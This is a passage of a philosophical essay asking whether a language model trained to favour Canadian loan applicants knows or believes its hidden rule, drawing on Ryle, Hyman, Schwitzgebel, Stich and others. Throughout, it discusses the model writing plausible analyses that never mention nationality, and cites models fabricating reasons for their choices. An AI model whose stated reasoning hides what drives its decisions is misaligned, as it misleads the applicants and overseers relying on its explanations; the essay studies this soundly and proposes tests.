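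This account makes unstated knowledge easier to attribute in one way. A rider who can only say "like this" and demonstrate may still know a fact, so her lack of words doesn't count against her. But the account also makes such knowledge harder to attribute, for three reasons. First, if know-how is knowledge of a fact, it must meet the conditions for such knowledge, which many philosophers take to include belief and some kind of justification. Second, the fact is partly about the knower, since the rider knows that this is a way for *her* to ride, and a high score is no evidence that a model represents anything about itself. Third, the loan model's know-how would be knowledge that a certain way of handling applications works, not knowledge that Canadian applications get the label "approve". "Approve Canadians" might be only an observer's description of that way.

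Small's main objection is that the reply doesn't explain why some actions are intelligent and others stupid, which is what Ryle wanted to explain. A woman may know many ways to open a door, such as turning the knob, kicking the door near the lock or ordering a subordinate to open it. Knowing that each would work doesn't explain why she sensibly turns the knob. Even then she might twist so hard that the knob comes off, so carrying out the action takes intelligence as well as choosing it. An intellectualist could describe the ways so finely that each allows only one exact movement, which leaves no room for clumsiness. But then the woman has to choose the right one among vastly more ways, and knowing that they all work explains her choice even less.

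Stanley's account relies partly on automatic mechanisms to apply what a person knows to the case at hand. Small argues that the intelligence then no longer belongs to the person. A mechanism also widens people's pupils in dim light, and we don't give them credit for that. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, Julia Tanney raises a related objection. She asks why we should suppose that there is a known fact behind the right behaviour if a mechanism can produce it without any intelligence in how the fact is applied.

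These objections weaken intellectualism more as a theory of intelligent action than as a theory of know-how. An intellectualist could admit that something besides knowledge explains a skillful choice and still maintain that the rider knows a fact. The objections are also awkward to apply to language models, because automatic mechanisms handle every step from prompt to text. If that were enough to rule out intelligence, it would settle the dispute for all models without anyone examining what a particular one can do. Ryle's own test is more useful here, because he judged a performance by what the performer could do in other circumstances.

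### Drilled seals and fluent speakers

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle argues that a clock that keeps good time and a circus seal that performs its tricks flawlessly are not "intelligent", because they meet standards without applying them. A skilled person is ready to notice and correct lapses, improve on successes and learn from other people's examples.

Ryle connects this with two ways of learning. Recruits learn to slope arms by drill, which produces a habit they can exercise perfectly without thinking. When they learn to shoot and read maps, their training produces skills, because they learn what counts as a mistake and how to correct it, and so each can judge his own performance. Small explains that Ryle regarded a skill as a "multi-track" disposition, meaning one that shows itself in many kinds of act.

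A fluent speaker passes this test. English speakers who can't say which "is" moves to the front of a question still wince when somebody moves the wrong one. They correct their own slips mid-sentence, and they can break a rule on purpose to make a joke. A parent who has never read a grammar book will correct a child who says "runned". The ability to state rules can't be what separates these speakers from the seals, since both lack it. So the loan model's not mentioning nationality doesn't show that it has only a habit.

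The experiment shows no sign that the model corrects itself. On the 2,000 test applications, about ten of its recommendations went against the nationality rule, and nobody checked whether it would treat those as mistakes. The judging during training also happened outside the model, which resembles drill, but the method of teaching can't settle whether the model has a skill. Children also learn to talk partly through other people's reactions, and talking is a skill.

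The model's behaviour is also less rigid than a seal's. It wrote a different analysis for each applicant and could make the same $1,090 deficit look trivial or alarming, depending on the verdict it was about to give. We would call a clerk who did that a resourceful advocate. *Acting automatically* (Hertzberg, 2023) describes Ryle as treating skills and habits as a dichotomy, but the loan model seems to combine a fixed preference for Canadians with a flexible ability to justify it in writing. Ryle allowed for something like this when he remarked that skills contain habits.

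A simple test for correction would be to show the trained model a file of its past decisions, including one approved American, and ask which decision was an error. If it picked out the American, it would be applying the rule as a standard. Another test would be to show it the two analyses of the $1,090 deficit side by side. A model that was trying to predict repayment should notice that they can't both be right.

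Even if the model passed, Ryle wouldn't have said that it had known the rule "implicitly" all along. He dismissed this way of talking as a "shuffle", because a fool could have the same implicit knowledge and still not know how to use it. He was objecting to the idea that a skilled person silently acknowledges a set of truths. Davies's tacit knowledge requires only an internal structure that causes the behaviour, so Ryle's complaint about the fool doesn't apply to it. But finding such a structure wouldn't show that the behaviour was intelligent in Ryle's sense.

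### Knowing a fact as an ability

Ryle's contrast suggests that a model might know how to sort applicants without knowing any fact about how they are sorted. But ordinary speech doesn't clearly separate knowing how from knowing that. Tanney points out that one can say a puppy trained to sit on command knows how to sit when told or knows that he should sit when told, and both describe the same training. Someone who says that the loan model "knows that Canadians get approved" may likewise mean only that it approves them.

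Several philosophers have gone further and argued that knowing a fact is itself an ability. Ryle took a step in this direction at the end of his 1946 address, with the example of a man who can recite a table of road distances from Oxford. The man can give the distance to Henley at once. But if someone tells him how far Nettlebed is from Henley, he can't work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford, and he can't spot a bad estimate on a map. Ryle says that such a man no longer really knows the distance, because he has it only as a museum has an exhibit, and knowledge should be more like a tool in a workshop.

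Longworth (2025), in *Knowledge as a Capacity*, explains that Ryle later took belief to be a tendency and knowledge to be a capacity to get things right. Someone who believes something tends to say it and is correct if the facts happen to match, whereas someone who knows it does not get it right by accident. For instance, a child can tell the time if she reliably reads the clock wherever the hands are, but not if she calls out hours at random.

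The loan model meets this standard fairly well for the labels. Its recommendations didn't match them by accident, because it was trained on them, and when the researchers reversed the labels, the model learned the reverse. Any belief it has about whether Canadians repay their loans doesn't meet the standard, because the training didn't settle that question.

The philosopher John Hyman developed a more demanding version, in which knowing a fact means being able to be guided by it. To be guided by a fact is to act, think or feel something for the reason that the fact is true. Longworth illustrates this with a skater called Edmund. If Edmund stops skating because he is too drunk to continue, his drunkenness may explain why he stops without being his reason for stopping. If he keeps to the edge of a pond because the ice in the middle is thin, that can be his reason, provided he knows the ice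 is thin. In an example from Jennifer Hornsby, a friend who has no idea how thick the ice is tells Edmund that it is thin, just to keep him away from the middle. By luck, the friend is right. Edmund believes something true and acts on it, but the thinness of the ice isn't what guides him.

The sentence "The model approved the loan because the applicant was Canadian" has the same two readings. Nationality might have influenced the model the way drink influences a skater, or the model's reason for approving might have been that the applicant was Canadian. The published tests show that nationality changed the decision, which is true on both readings. To support the second reading, an experimenter would need to find that the applicant's nationality, or the bank's policy on it, also guides other things the model does, such as advising a Canadian on whether to apply.

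On Hyman's account, people can know a fact they never mention, because it can still guide them. Longworth contrasts this with an older view held by John Cook Wilson. For Cook Wilson, to know a fact when one isn't thinking about it is to be able to bring it to mind. Knowledge makes it possible to act on the fact, but that ability is separate from the knowledge, just as sight helps people avoid obstacles although sight itself is only the ability to see. On this view, if the loan model could never bring the rule to mind, that would count heavily against the claim that it knows the rule, however well it followed it. Longworth doesn't choose between the two accounts, but he argues that even Ryle has reason to give awareness a role, since people who can't recall a fact at a given moment can't act on it as a reason then either.

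Someone may be able to act on a fact without yet knowing it, a complication Longworth raises in connection with an objection of Williamson's. Suppose it is raining and someone indoors hasn't noticed. She could easily find out by glancing out of the window, so in a sense she can take an umbrella because it is raining, but she doesn't yet know that it is. Likewise, if a model could work out its own rule from a table of its past decisions, a correct answer after reading the table wouldn't show that it had known the rule before.

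Stephen Hetherington's *How to Know* (2011) takes the idea furthest. It defends practicalism, the view that knowing a fact is knowing how to register it accurately. People can exercise this ability by believing the fact, stating it, answering questions about it or acting on it, and no single one of these is essential. Because the ability can be wide or narrow, a fact can be known better or worse. A practicalist could therefore say that the loan model knows the labelling rule poorly, because so far it has shown only one way of registering the rule. That may be the most natural description of the case, but it settles the dispute by using "know" more loosely.

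### What machines know how to do

Ability accounts appeal to people who study language models because experimenters can test an ability without first deciding whether a model has a mind. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) grant language models "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a system's ability to perform tasks across relevant domains. They suggest that models acquire it by learning to recognise what task a text presents. For example, "In summary" at the start of a paragraph signals a summary, and a model that detects this will predict the next words better.

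Yildirim and Paul contrast this with worldly knowledge, which draws on a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of things and how they affect one another. They asked GPT-4 whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It correctly chose the ball on the box ten times out of ten. When they used the words "sphere" and "cube" instead, it wrongly chose the cube on the sphere eight times out of ten. Someone imagining the objects wouldn't change their answer because of the wording, so GPT-4 may have been comparing how familiar the phrases were.

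They also describe evidence that text prediction can produce a world model, at least in a small domain. Li and colleagues trained a language model on more than a million sequences of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board. The researchers could still read the state of the board from the model's internal activity, and when they altered the board state represented there, the model's predictions of legal moves changed to match.

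The loan model's preference fits the instrumental side of this division. It lets the model do a task well, but the training data contained nothing about Canada or credit that a world model could represent. The function-guessing experiment is closer to Othello, because the hidden function, which swaps the numbers in each of eight pairs, has a structure that a model could represent. GPT-4o's probabilities suggest that it learned either some of that structure or a shortcut that gives similar results.

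Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, reject this approach. A map doesn't know the way home, they argue, and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. In their view, language models are also tools, and the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use them. They also object to the use of "instrumental", which psychologists use for learning how one's own actions bring about outcomes. Someone who watches lights on a wall turn green, yellow and red can predict the next colour without understanding that a traffic light outside is causing them.

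The second objection has less force against the loan model than against a model that has only predicted text. The scores that the loan model's responses earned changed what it would write next time, which at least outwardly resembles learning from the results of one's actions. The first objection depends entirely on the claim that language models never really do anything, not on how they learned. Goddu and colleagues mostly assert this claim, and the map comparison doesn't establish it, because a map gives no response until someone reads it.

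In *Deep Learning and Knowledge*, Gillies (2024) applies Ryle's distinction more directly. He argues that neural networks have know-how, since they do things that count as skills in people, such as translating or playing Go. They mostly lack "knowledge with a rationale", which comes with an explanation that people can understand and check. For example, the ancient Greeks and Romans had always seen day follow night within twenty-four hours, but an astronomer who knows why this happens also knows that it fails in the far north. Gillies warns against using a neural network to choose job applicants because it might have learned biases from past decisions, and those biases could go undetected without an explicit rationale.

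The loan model shows that this warning doesn't go far enough. It gave an explicit, readable rationale for every decision, so an employer who asked for reasons would have received them, but no single rationale made the bias easier to detect.

Gillies's test for know-how is also easier to pass than Ryle's. He says we can find out whether a girl can play chess by challenging her to a game. This works because people who play chess well can generally also spot their blunders and adapt to an odd opening. But a machine may succeed without being able to correct itself, and a test of success alone would credit a drilled seal with know-how. In *Knowing How in the Age of Machines*, Lavagnoli Gonzalez asks whether such systems have genuine practical knowledge or only rote skills. She suggests that their opacity reflects Ryle's idea that people can know how to do something without being able to explain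 the rules behind it. The parallel removes one objection to crediting machines with know-how, but it gives no reason for doing so, because a drilled seal can't explain itself either.

### The thermostat

A thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold, and this is no accident, because its makers designed it to. If knowing a fact is being able to get things right, the thermostat seems to know that the room is cold. Any account that treats knowledge as an ability has to deal with this case.

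Ryle and Hyman can both exclude the thermostat. Like the clock, it meets a standard that it doesn't apply, and it can't notice when it has clicked on by mistake. The cold makes it click but isn't its reason for clicking, much as drink makes Edmund stop. But a critic could answer that deciding whether something applies a standard, or acts for a reason, may be as hard as deciding whether it knows, and that people dispute exactly this about language models.

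A better way to separate the cases is to ask how widely a system can use the information. A thermostat uses information about the cold only to operate one switch. A person who knows that the room is cold can also recommend a coat, allow for a window that someone has left open, and do much else that nobody could list in advance. The difference is one of degree, but experimenters can measure it without a theory of reasons.

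The example of the man with the road distances suggests how to apply this to the loan model. An experimenter could tell the model that 300 of the 500 people in a queue are Canadian and the rest American, and ask how many the bank will approve. A copy of the model from before the training would have no reason to say 300. If the trained model said 300, it would be able to use the labelling rule for arithmetic, a task that the scoring never rewarded. The experimenter could also tell the model that the bank now ignores nationality, and see whether its preference for Canadians disappears. If the preference persisted, and the rule affected only loan recommendations, then with respect to that rule the model would be close to a thermostat, even though it can write fluently about credit.

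GPT-4o's grasp of the swapping rule already looks narrow by this measure, because it appears in the model's immediate answers but not in its written reasoning.

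## Belief as a habit of action

Many philosophers define belief in terms of responses. On their view, to believe that a bridge is safe is to be ready to walk across it. If they are right, the omission of nationality from the loan model's stated reasoning matters less than it seems to, because people can believe things they never say, and the model is certainly ready to approve Canadians. Most people, however, would say that a thermostat responds to the cold without believing anything about it.

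### From Bain to Dewey

The Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain argued in 1859 that belief "has no meaning except in reference to our actions". Engel (2005) explains in *Belief as a Disposition to Act* that this was new because David Hume had taken a belief to be an especially vivid idea, which meant that nobody could have a belief without being conscious of it. Under Bain's definition, people can believe things they aren't thinking about.

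Charles Peirce, the American founder of pragmatism, described his philosophy as little more than a consequence of Bain's definition. He added that a belief is a habit that lasts until a surprise begins to break it up, and that doubt is the lack of such a habit. A habit covers what someone would do as well as what they have done, so a person can believe that fire is dangerous without having been near a fire.

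Not every habit is a belief, though. A man who always puts his left leg into his trousers first isn't expressing a belief. Peirce's answer was that beliefs are active in the imagination. When the man imagines getting dressed, he probably doesn't picture which leg goes first. But if he believes that fire is dangerous and imagines one bursting out beside him, he also imagines jumping back. An experimenter could test the loan model in a similar way by asking it for a story about a bank whose customers stop paying. If it made the defaulters mostly American, and hadn't done so before its training, its preference would be more like the belief about fire than the dressing habit.

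The philosopher Frank Ramsey explained how actions could determine what a belief is about. He described a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with them. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if, and only if, they are poisonous, so Ramsey thought one might call the chicken's behaviour a belief that they are poisonous. He also proposed measuring the strength of a belief by the odds someone will accept when betting on it. If a woman will stake at most £3 to win £1 on a bet that it won't rain tomorrow, her degree of belief that it won't rain is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75.

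During the loan model's training, approving an applicant earned points if and only if the application was labelled "approve", whether or not the applicant would repay. So if earning points counts as useful to the model, then by Ramsey's method the belief that fits its behaviour is that Canadians get the label "approve", not that they repay. That assumption is questionable, because a poisoned chicken has an upset stomach, and it isn't clear that anything comparable happens to a model with a low score.

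John Dewey emphasised how people arrive at their beliefs. He compared reaching a conclusion to signing a contract, because the inquirer takes on a commitment and relies on it in later inquiries. He also thought that people take over many of their habits from the groups they grow up in. The loan model's phrases about stable jobs and financial strain are habits of this kind. The model could already write like a loan officer, and the new training changed which applicants got which phrases.

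### How a habit differs from a disposition

A poker is strong even if nobody ever tries to bend it. Its strength is a disposition, a standing tendency to respond in a certain way, but nobody would call it a habit. For Ramsey, a habit need not be acquired, since he counted instincts as habits too. Morelli (2025), in *Habits and Dispositions in Frank Ramsey's Philosophy*, argues that Ramsey took a mental habit to be a rule or method of thought, such as inferring that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow. Dispositions are the tendencies these habits produce, such as a tendency to leave yellow toadstools alone. We can criticise a habit of thought, but not a poker's strength, for leading mostly to false opinions.

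Ramsey used habits to explain general beliefs. He held that to believe all men are mortal is partly to say so and partly to believe, whenever one meets a man, that he is mortal. The loan model does something like the second part without the first. When an applicant is Canadian, it tends to write that the applicant will probably repay, but it never writes the general claim that Canadians repay.

Ramsey also noticed that habit "telescopes" thought. In Cambridge he could walk to the Union library without thinking about which street it was in. An experienced loan officer might go straight from "Canadian" to "good risk", having once thought about the connection. As far as the published results show, the loan model never went through that earlier stage, because it didn't give nationality as a reason before the training either.

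### One action, many pairs of belief and desire

In 1932, Ramsey's friend Richard Braithwaite summed up the theory by writing that to believe something is to be disposed to act as if it were true. Engel sets out several objections to this definition.

No action follows from a belief alone, and this is the most important point for the loan model. Someone who believes that the ice on a lake is thin will usually keep off it and warn children away. But if he wants an enemy dead, he may advise that enemy to step onto it. Conversely, someone may stay off ice he thinks is safe because he dislikes skating.

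The loan model's recommendations also fit several pairs of belief and desire. The model might believe that Canadians repay more reliably and want to recommend loans that borrowers will repay, as instructed. It might believe that Canadians get the label "approve" and want its answers to match the labels. Or it might just "want" to approve Canadians and have no beliefs about repayment or labels. All three would produce the same recommendations on the 2,000 test applications.

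On the dispositional approach, a desire is a pattern of tendencies, as a belief is, so attributing desires to a model is no more doubtful than attributing beliefs to it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys theories of both states and concludes that almost all of them allow language agents, meaning systems that use a language model to pursue goals, to have beliefs and desires.

An experimenter can separate the pairs by changing the model's goal. Suppose the experimenter tells the model that it now works for a debt collector, who wants to know which of two borrowers, a Canadian and an American, will stop paying. A model that believes Canadians repay more reliably should pick the American. If it knows only how the training applications were labelled, it has no reason to pick either. If it favours Canadians whenever it has to choose someone, whatever the purpose of the choice, it may pick the Canadian.

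### Acting as if something were true

For Engel, the most pressing objection is instead that actors and liars also act as if things were true, without believing them. He argues that belief aims at truth, but a tendency to act need not. A person who changes her mind through inquiry attends to the evidence, whereas hypnosis or drill just gives her new tendencies.

The loan model's training contained no evidence about whether Canadians repay, so it was drill with respect to that claim. The model behaves as one would expect of an actor playing a lender who trusts Canadians. The objection is weaker against the claim that Canadians get the label "approve", because the training did depend on whether that claim was true.

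Engel also points out that he might be talking loudly without realising it. If someone told him, he would believe it at once, though he didn't believe it a moment earlier. Similarly, asking the loan model whether Canadians are better risks might prompt it to form an opinion that it didn't have while it was judging applications.

The theory also faces more general difficulties. Philosophers disagree about whether dispositions are real features of things or just a way of summarising regularities. Some dispositions disappear in the situation that should trigger them, as when someone believes that spiders are awful until he meets one. And Galen Strawson imagined creatures whose beliefs could never affect what they do. Engel thinks a broader definition can deal with Strawson's case and with the dependence on desires. It would define a belief by its effects on other mental states as well as on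 action, all described relative to what the believer wants. But he doesn't think this definition explains how people commit themselves to a claim they have considered. To explain that, he uses Dewey's idea of commitment, as the philosopher Isaac Levi developed it, and argues that a belief can be both a disposition and something a person has undertaken to uphold.

### Schwitzgebel's three kinds of tendency

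*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) broadens the theory in a similar direction. Its example is Joe, who believes there is beer in his fridge. Some of Joe's tendencies are behavioural, such as going to the fridge when he wants a beer. Some are cognitive, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. Others are phenomenal, meaning tendencies to have conscious experiences, such as surprise on finding the fridge empty.

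Together these tendencies make up what Schwitzgebel calls a dispositional stereotype. On his account, having a belief is like being hot-tempered. A hot-tempered person tends to flare up at small provocations and cool down slowly, and being hot-tempered is just fitting that pattern well enough. No single tendency is necessary or sufficient for a belief, though some are more central than others.

A person can lack some of the tendencies that usually go with a belief and still hold it. Joe may believe he has beer but, because he is stingy, deny it when a thirsty guest arrives. He still believes it, because he denies it only in special circumstances and would fit the usual pattern again once the guest had gone.

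The loan model may avoid citing nationality because the subject is awkward, as Joe avoids mentioning his beer, but awkwardness probably doesn't explain all of its omissions. In *Do models say what they learn?*, the model also seldom gave the deciding factor as a reason when the hidden rule depended on education or occupation, which a lender can mention without embarrassment.

### Daniel and the working poor

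People sometimes sincerely assert one view but act on another. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, imagines a graduate student, Daniel, who sincerely insists that low-paid workers deserve as much respect as lawyers and professors. He argues about it with his uncle, votes accordingly and tips generously. But he defers to doctors and engineers without thinking, cares more about their approval, and has to make an effort to be nice to cleaners. When he tells a busser in a diner that bussing tables is as valuable as writing philosophy, they both notice how false it sounds.

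On the view Schwitzgebel calls intellectualism, sincerely endorsing a claim after reflection is enough, or nearly enough, for believing it, so Daniel believes in equal respect. Saul Kripke defended a similar principle, that a normal English speaker who sincerely assents to a sentence on reflection believes the claim it expresses. On the pragmatic view, which Schwitzgebel prefers, Daniel believes in equal respect only if he also lives accordingly.

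Schwitzgebel thinks that Daniel's case could reasonably go either way, and that we should choose between the pragmatic view and intellectualism by asking which use of "belief" serves us better. "Belief" is one of the most important words in philosophy, so he would keep it for the most important thing it could plausibly refer to, which is how people act, react and think in general. He would use "judgment" for what they endorse on reflection. He adds that intellectualism makes it too easy for people to think well of themselves. On that view, Daniel could find out what he believes by asking himself what sounds right, without looking at how he treats cleaners.

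A bank that relied on the loan model's analyses would make a mistake much like Daniel's. Each analysis sounds like an impartial assessment of someone's finances, and only the pattern of decisions shows that it isn't. But Schwitzgebel's argument is about which pattern we should call "belief", so the bank can't use it to find out which belief, if any, lies behind the decisions.

### In-between belief

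Schwitzgebel thinks Daniel is in between believing and not believing, much as someone may be brave in battle and cowardly at the dentist, so that a plain "yes" or "no" to "Is he brave?" would mislead. Similar cases arise when people gradually learn something, half forget it or deceive themselves. Being in between is different from being unsure. Daniel feels completely confident, but the rest of his life only partly fits what he says.

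Schwitzgebel thinks his account handles such cases better than the rival view that a belief is a representation stored in the mind, since a representation seems to be either stored or not. In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) reject his account and deny that it has this advantage.

In 2008 Tamar Gendler proposed a tidier description of people like Daniel. She distinguished beliefs from what she called aliefs, automatic and often emotional responses that can persist when a person knows better. A visitor to a glass walkway above the Grand Canyon believes it will hold, but trembles because of an alief that it is dangerous. On this view, Daniel believes in equal respect, and his deference comes from an alief.

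Schwitzgebel doubts that Daniel's tendencies divide so neatly. Daniel can be condescending in his most deliberate speeches, and he sometimes warms to a poor person spontaneously. The loan model's preference is also hard to classify as an alief. The visitor's trembling on the walkway happens apart from their reasoning, whereas nationality affected the model's recommendations mostly through about 300 tokens of connected analysis.

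On another rival view, Daniel's sincere declaration may not express a belief at all. In *Belief and Knowledge*, Carruthers describes a juror who weighs the evidence and makes up her mind that the defendant is guilty. Building on work by Keith Frankish, he argues that she has often formed an intention instead, committing herself to think and act in future on the assumption that the defendant is guilty. She may later be reminded of the commitment and carry it out, as with any other intention. Or she may remember making up her mind, conclude that she believes the defendant is guilty, and act accordingly because she wants to be consistent. Frankish still calls such states beliefs, but Carruthers doesn't. If Carruthers is right, Daniel has committed himself to treating people as equals but often fails to do so.

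### The loan model's tendencies

The table below applies Schwitzgebel's method to the belief that Canadians repay more reliably than Americans. Its last column asks whether the model would behave in the same way if it simply favoured Canadians. The results are those in *Do models say what they learn?*

| What someone with the belief would tend to do | What the loan model does | Would simply favouring Canadians lead to the same behaviour? |
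|---|---|---|
| Recommend loans to Canadians over similar Americans | Matches: about 99.5% of recommendations follow nationality | Yes |
| Describe a Canadian's finances more hopefully | Matches: a $1,090 deficit is minor for the Canadian and a strain for the American | Yes |
| Predict that a particular Canadian will repay | Matches: its approvals tend to end with such a remark | Yes |
| Give nationality as a reason when judging risk | Doesn't match: it never does | No, it could leave the model with nothing to say about risk |
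| Change a recommendation when the applicant's nationality changes | Mostly doesn't match: about 85% stay the same if the old reasoning is kept | Yes |
| Refuse a Canadian who plainly can't afford the loan | Untested: every applicant's expenses were close to their income | Probably not |
| Say, when asked, that Canadians are better risks | Untested | Not necessarily |
| Pick the American when asked who will stop paying | Untested | Not necessarily |
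| Drop the preference after seeing that both groups repay equally | Untested | No |
| Feel surprised when a Canadian defaults | No accepted test | No |

Favouring Canadians would also explain every match in the table, so the matches give no reason to prefer the belief as an explanation. The most useful experiments would test the clearly insolvent Canadian and the equal repayment figures, because the two explanations predict different behaviour in those cases. For now the model isn't even a clear in-between case. Daniel is one because we know nearly everything about how he behaves, and some of it suggests belief while some suggests its absence, whereas nobody has yet looked at half of what the loan model would do.

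### What Schwitzgebel says about language models

Schwitzgebel's latest detailed statement on language models is *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* (2025). Superficialism about belief is his view that what someone believes depends entirely on how they act, think and feel, or would in other circumstances, and not on the underlying mechanisms. An alien with a completely different kind of brain could believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it recoiled from them, refused to buy them and thought less of anyone who wore them. So on his view it wouldn't matter whether the loan model has one mechanism for all Canadians or a separate one for those over sixty, as long as the resulting tendencies were stable.

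Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that the techniques researchers use to find belief-like states inside models are too fragile to rely on without supporting evidence from behaviour.

The phenomenal tendencies are an obstacle for language models. Schwitzgebel thinks that anything without conscious experience could be at best an in-between believer. Because he expects people to go on disagreeing about whether AI systems are conscious, he introduces a substitute, belief*, which leaves consciousness out. A language model believes* a claim if it meets roughly five conditions:

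- it consistently affirms the claim when asked;
- it often brings the claim up where it is relevant;
- it rarely denies the claim or professes ignorance of it;
- it draws the obvious conclusions from the claim when they matter to what it is writing;
- it keeps to all this unless it gets new evidence.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then counted along the row and concluded it was cobalt. He judged that the models of the time didn't generally meet his conditions, but probably did for common knowledge such as the capital of France.

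Those models are now long out of date. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that early language models weren't coherent enough for it to be much use to describe them as having beliefs, but that highly capable ones behave coherently enough for researchers to predict their behaviour well by describing them this way. The tests covered only one-off decisions, and the researchers grant that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence inconclusive on whether language models have robust dispositions to act. General coherence also wouldn't settle what a small model believes about one rule it has just learned.

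The loan model's record on the repayment claim is mixed under Schwitzgebel's five conditions. The model regularly writes that a particular Canadian will probably repay, which would follow from the claim. But its analyses never included the claim itself, though it was relevant to all of them. The other three conditions depend on how the model would respond if someone asked about the claim or challenged it.

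### Whether saying so counts for more

Schwitzgebel points out that we use belief reports both to convey what a person would say and to predict what the person will do. Daniel's actions don't match what he says, and Schwitzgebel gives his statements perhaps half or a quarter of the weight in judging what he believes. He thinks such statements matter as one part of how a person lives, but have no special authority in settling what the person believes.

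His contrast between talking and living is harder to draw for a model that only writes. The loan model's "approve" is text, just like the analysis before it, but the two have different consequences. A bank would pay out money because of the recommendation and file the analysis away. In training, too, only the recommendation's content affected the score. The recommendation is therefore the better candidate for a counterpart to how a person lives.

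Carruthers's view suggests that a statement could count for more if it acts as a commitment, because a commitment changes what comes after it. The loan model's analyses do this to a limited extent. Once the model has written that an applicant is a poor risk, it usually rejects the applicant even if the experimenter has since changed "American" to "Canadian". But its analysis covers one applicant and affects nothing outside that response, whereas the juror's commitment can last for years and apply to questions she hasn't yet considered.

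Suppose an experimenter asked the loan model whether Canadians are better risks and it said no. An intellectualist who took the answer as sincere would conclude that the model believes Canadians and Americans are equally good risks. But sincerity is hard to establish here. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* describes models that learned to solve tasks without written reasoning, then made up incorrect reasons when asked to explain their choices. A better test would be to leave the answer in the conversation and give the model another hundred applications. If it began to treat Canadians and Americans alike, it would be acting on its "no" as a commitment. If it went on approving only the Canadians, its "no" would be about as informative as Daniel's speech to the busser.

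## When information is too isolated to count as a belief

The loan model has favored Canadians in only one task, judging loan applications. A critic could argue that this tendency is too narrow to count as a belief, however reliable it is. People's brains also contain much information that serves a single purpose, and hardly anyone would call it a belief.

### Stich's subdoxastic states

The psychologist Eckhard Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a young woman, one of which had been retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly found her more attractive in the retouched photograph, but they couldn't say why, and most couldn't point to any difference between the two. Something in each man's brain must have registered the size of the pupils. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, says that the men nevertheless didn't believe that the pupils were larger in one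 photograph. He calls the state that carried this information subdoxastic, meaning that it helps produce beliefs but isn't itself a belief.

Stich thinks two features set beliefs apart. The first is conscious access, which means that people can normally become aware of what they believe and report it, as they do when asked for their mother's maiden name. The second is inferential integration, which means that a belief can combine with almost any other belief to yield new ones. For example, a man who believes that the woman's pupils are larger in one of Hess's photographs, and then notices that her earlobes are larger too, may conclude that several of her features are enlarged. One of Hess's subjects who noticed the earlobes probably wouldn't, although his brain had registered the pupils.

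The rules of grammar are a purer case. Suppose a speaker's brain stores some rule of English, and she reads in a magazine that if English has this rule, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. A linguist who believes that English has the rule will conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but the speaker won't, even though her brain may use the rule whenever she listens to someone. The stored rule affects what she understands people to have said and which sentences sound right to her, but not much else.

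Early vision is even more isolated. Béla Julesz showed viewers two grids of random dots, one to each eye. The grids were identical except that one patch was shifted sideways in one of them, and viewers saw that patch float in front of the other dots or behind them. Their visual systems must have measured the shift, but the viewers couldn't report the measurement or reason from it. Information probably can't travel the other way either. A viewer who was told about the shift would believe it, but her belief wouldn't produce the corresponding state in her visual system.

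The philosopher Gilbert Harman drew the opposite conclusion from such cases. He thought that people use cues like these to infer how far away things are, and that only beliefs can take part in inference, so he counted even the stimulation of the retina as a belief. Stich agrees that this may well be inference but denies that only beliefs can take part in it. He also points out that Harman couldn't say what the retina's "belief" is a belief about. If we called all these states beliefs, we would need a new word for the ones that people can report and reason with. Anyone who calls every informative state inside a language model a belief has the same problem.

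### Evans's rat

A rat that gets sick from a poisonous food avoids that food afterwards. Ramsey was willing to call a chicken's similar avoidance of caterpillars a belief. Evans (1981), in *Reply*, objected to saying that the rat has a belief.

Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, compares a woman who believes that a substance is poisonous with a rat that avoids a food after falling ill. The woman may avoid the substance, keep it away from her family, or feed it to them. She may swallow a little every day to build up resistance, or enough to make her ill and get her out of an obligation. Her belief can serve many projects, depending on what else she believes and wants. The rat's state only stops it from eating the food, so saying that the rat "believes" the food is poisonous adds nothing to saying that it once fell ill and now avoids the food. Wright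 suggests that we might change our minds if the rat moved the food to a place where a rival feeds, kept its young away from it and put some in the experimenter's tea.

Evans argued against the idea that speakers unconsciously believe the principles of a theory of meaning for their language. Such a principle might state which things the word "bald" applies to. If a speaker's brain contains a state corresponding to this principle, it only helps her understand sentences containing "bald". Wright can't think of any desire that would lead her to use it for anything else.

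John Campbell objected that some ordinary knowledge, such as knowledge of the plot of *Bleak House*, also has few uses. Wright replied that the test is whether the effects of the knowledge vary with the person's other beliefs and desires. Someone who knows how the novel ends can tell a friend, lie about it, or keep quiet to avoid spoiling it.

Waights Hickman argues that speakers' competence consists partly in knowledge of meaning that is available to their reasoning. If so, language is not a good example of isolation, which would weaken the case of "bald" but not the case of the dots.

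Evans still called the speaker's state tacit knowledge. He meant a disposition with a real cause inside the speaker, which is close to Davies's conditions. Wright asks why we should then describe the state in terms of meaning at all. We could list the sentences the speaker understands and add that a single brain state helps her understand every one that contains "bald". Similarly, if one component of the loan model turned "Canadian" into approvals, we could say so without adding that the model tacitly knows that Canadians get approved.

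### The argument against the loan model

The case against belief can be set out in three steps:

1. A belief can combine with almost any of the believer's other beliefs, and its effects on behaviour depend on what the believer wants.
2. The state that makes the loan model approve Canadians leads only to favourable analyses and approvals, whatever else the model has learned and whatever goal it is given.
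3. So that state isn't a belief.

We have good evidence for the counterpart of step 2 in grammar and early vision. As Stich remarks, writing a grammar would be much less work if people were aware of the rules they use. For the loan model, step 2 is a guess, because nobody has given the model a task other than judging applications in which the rule would be useful.

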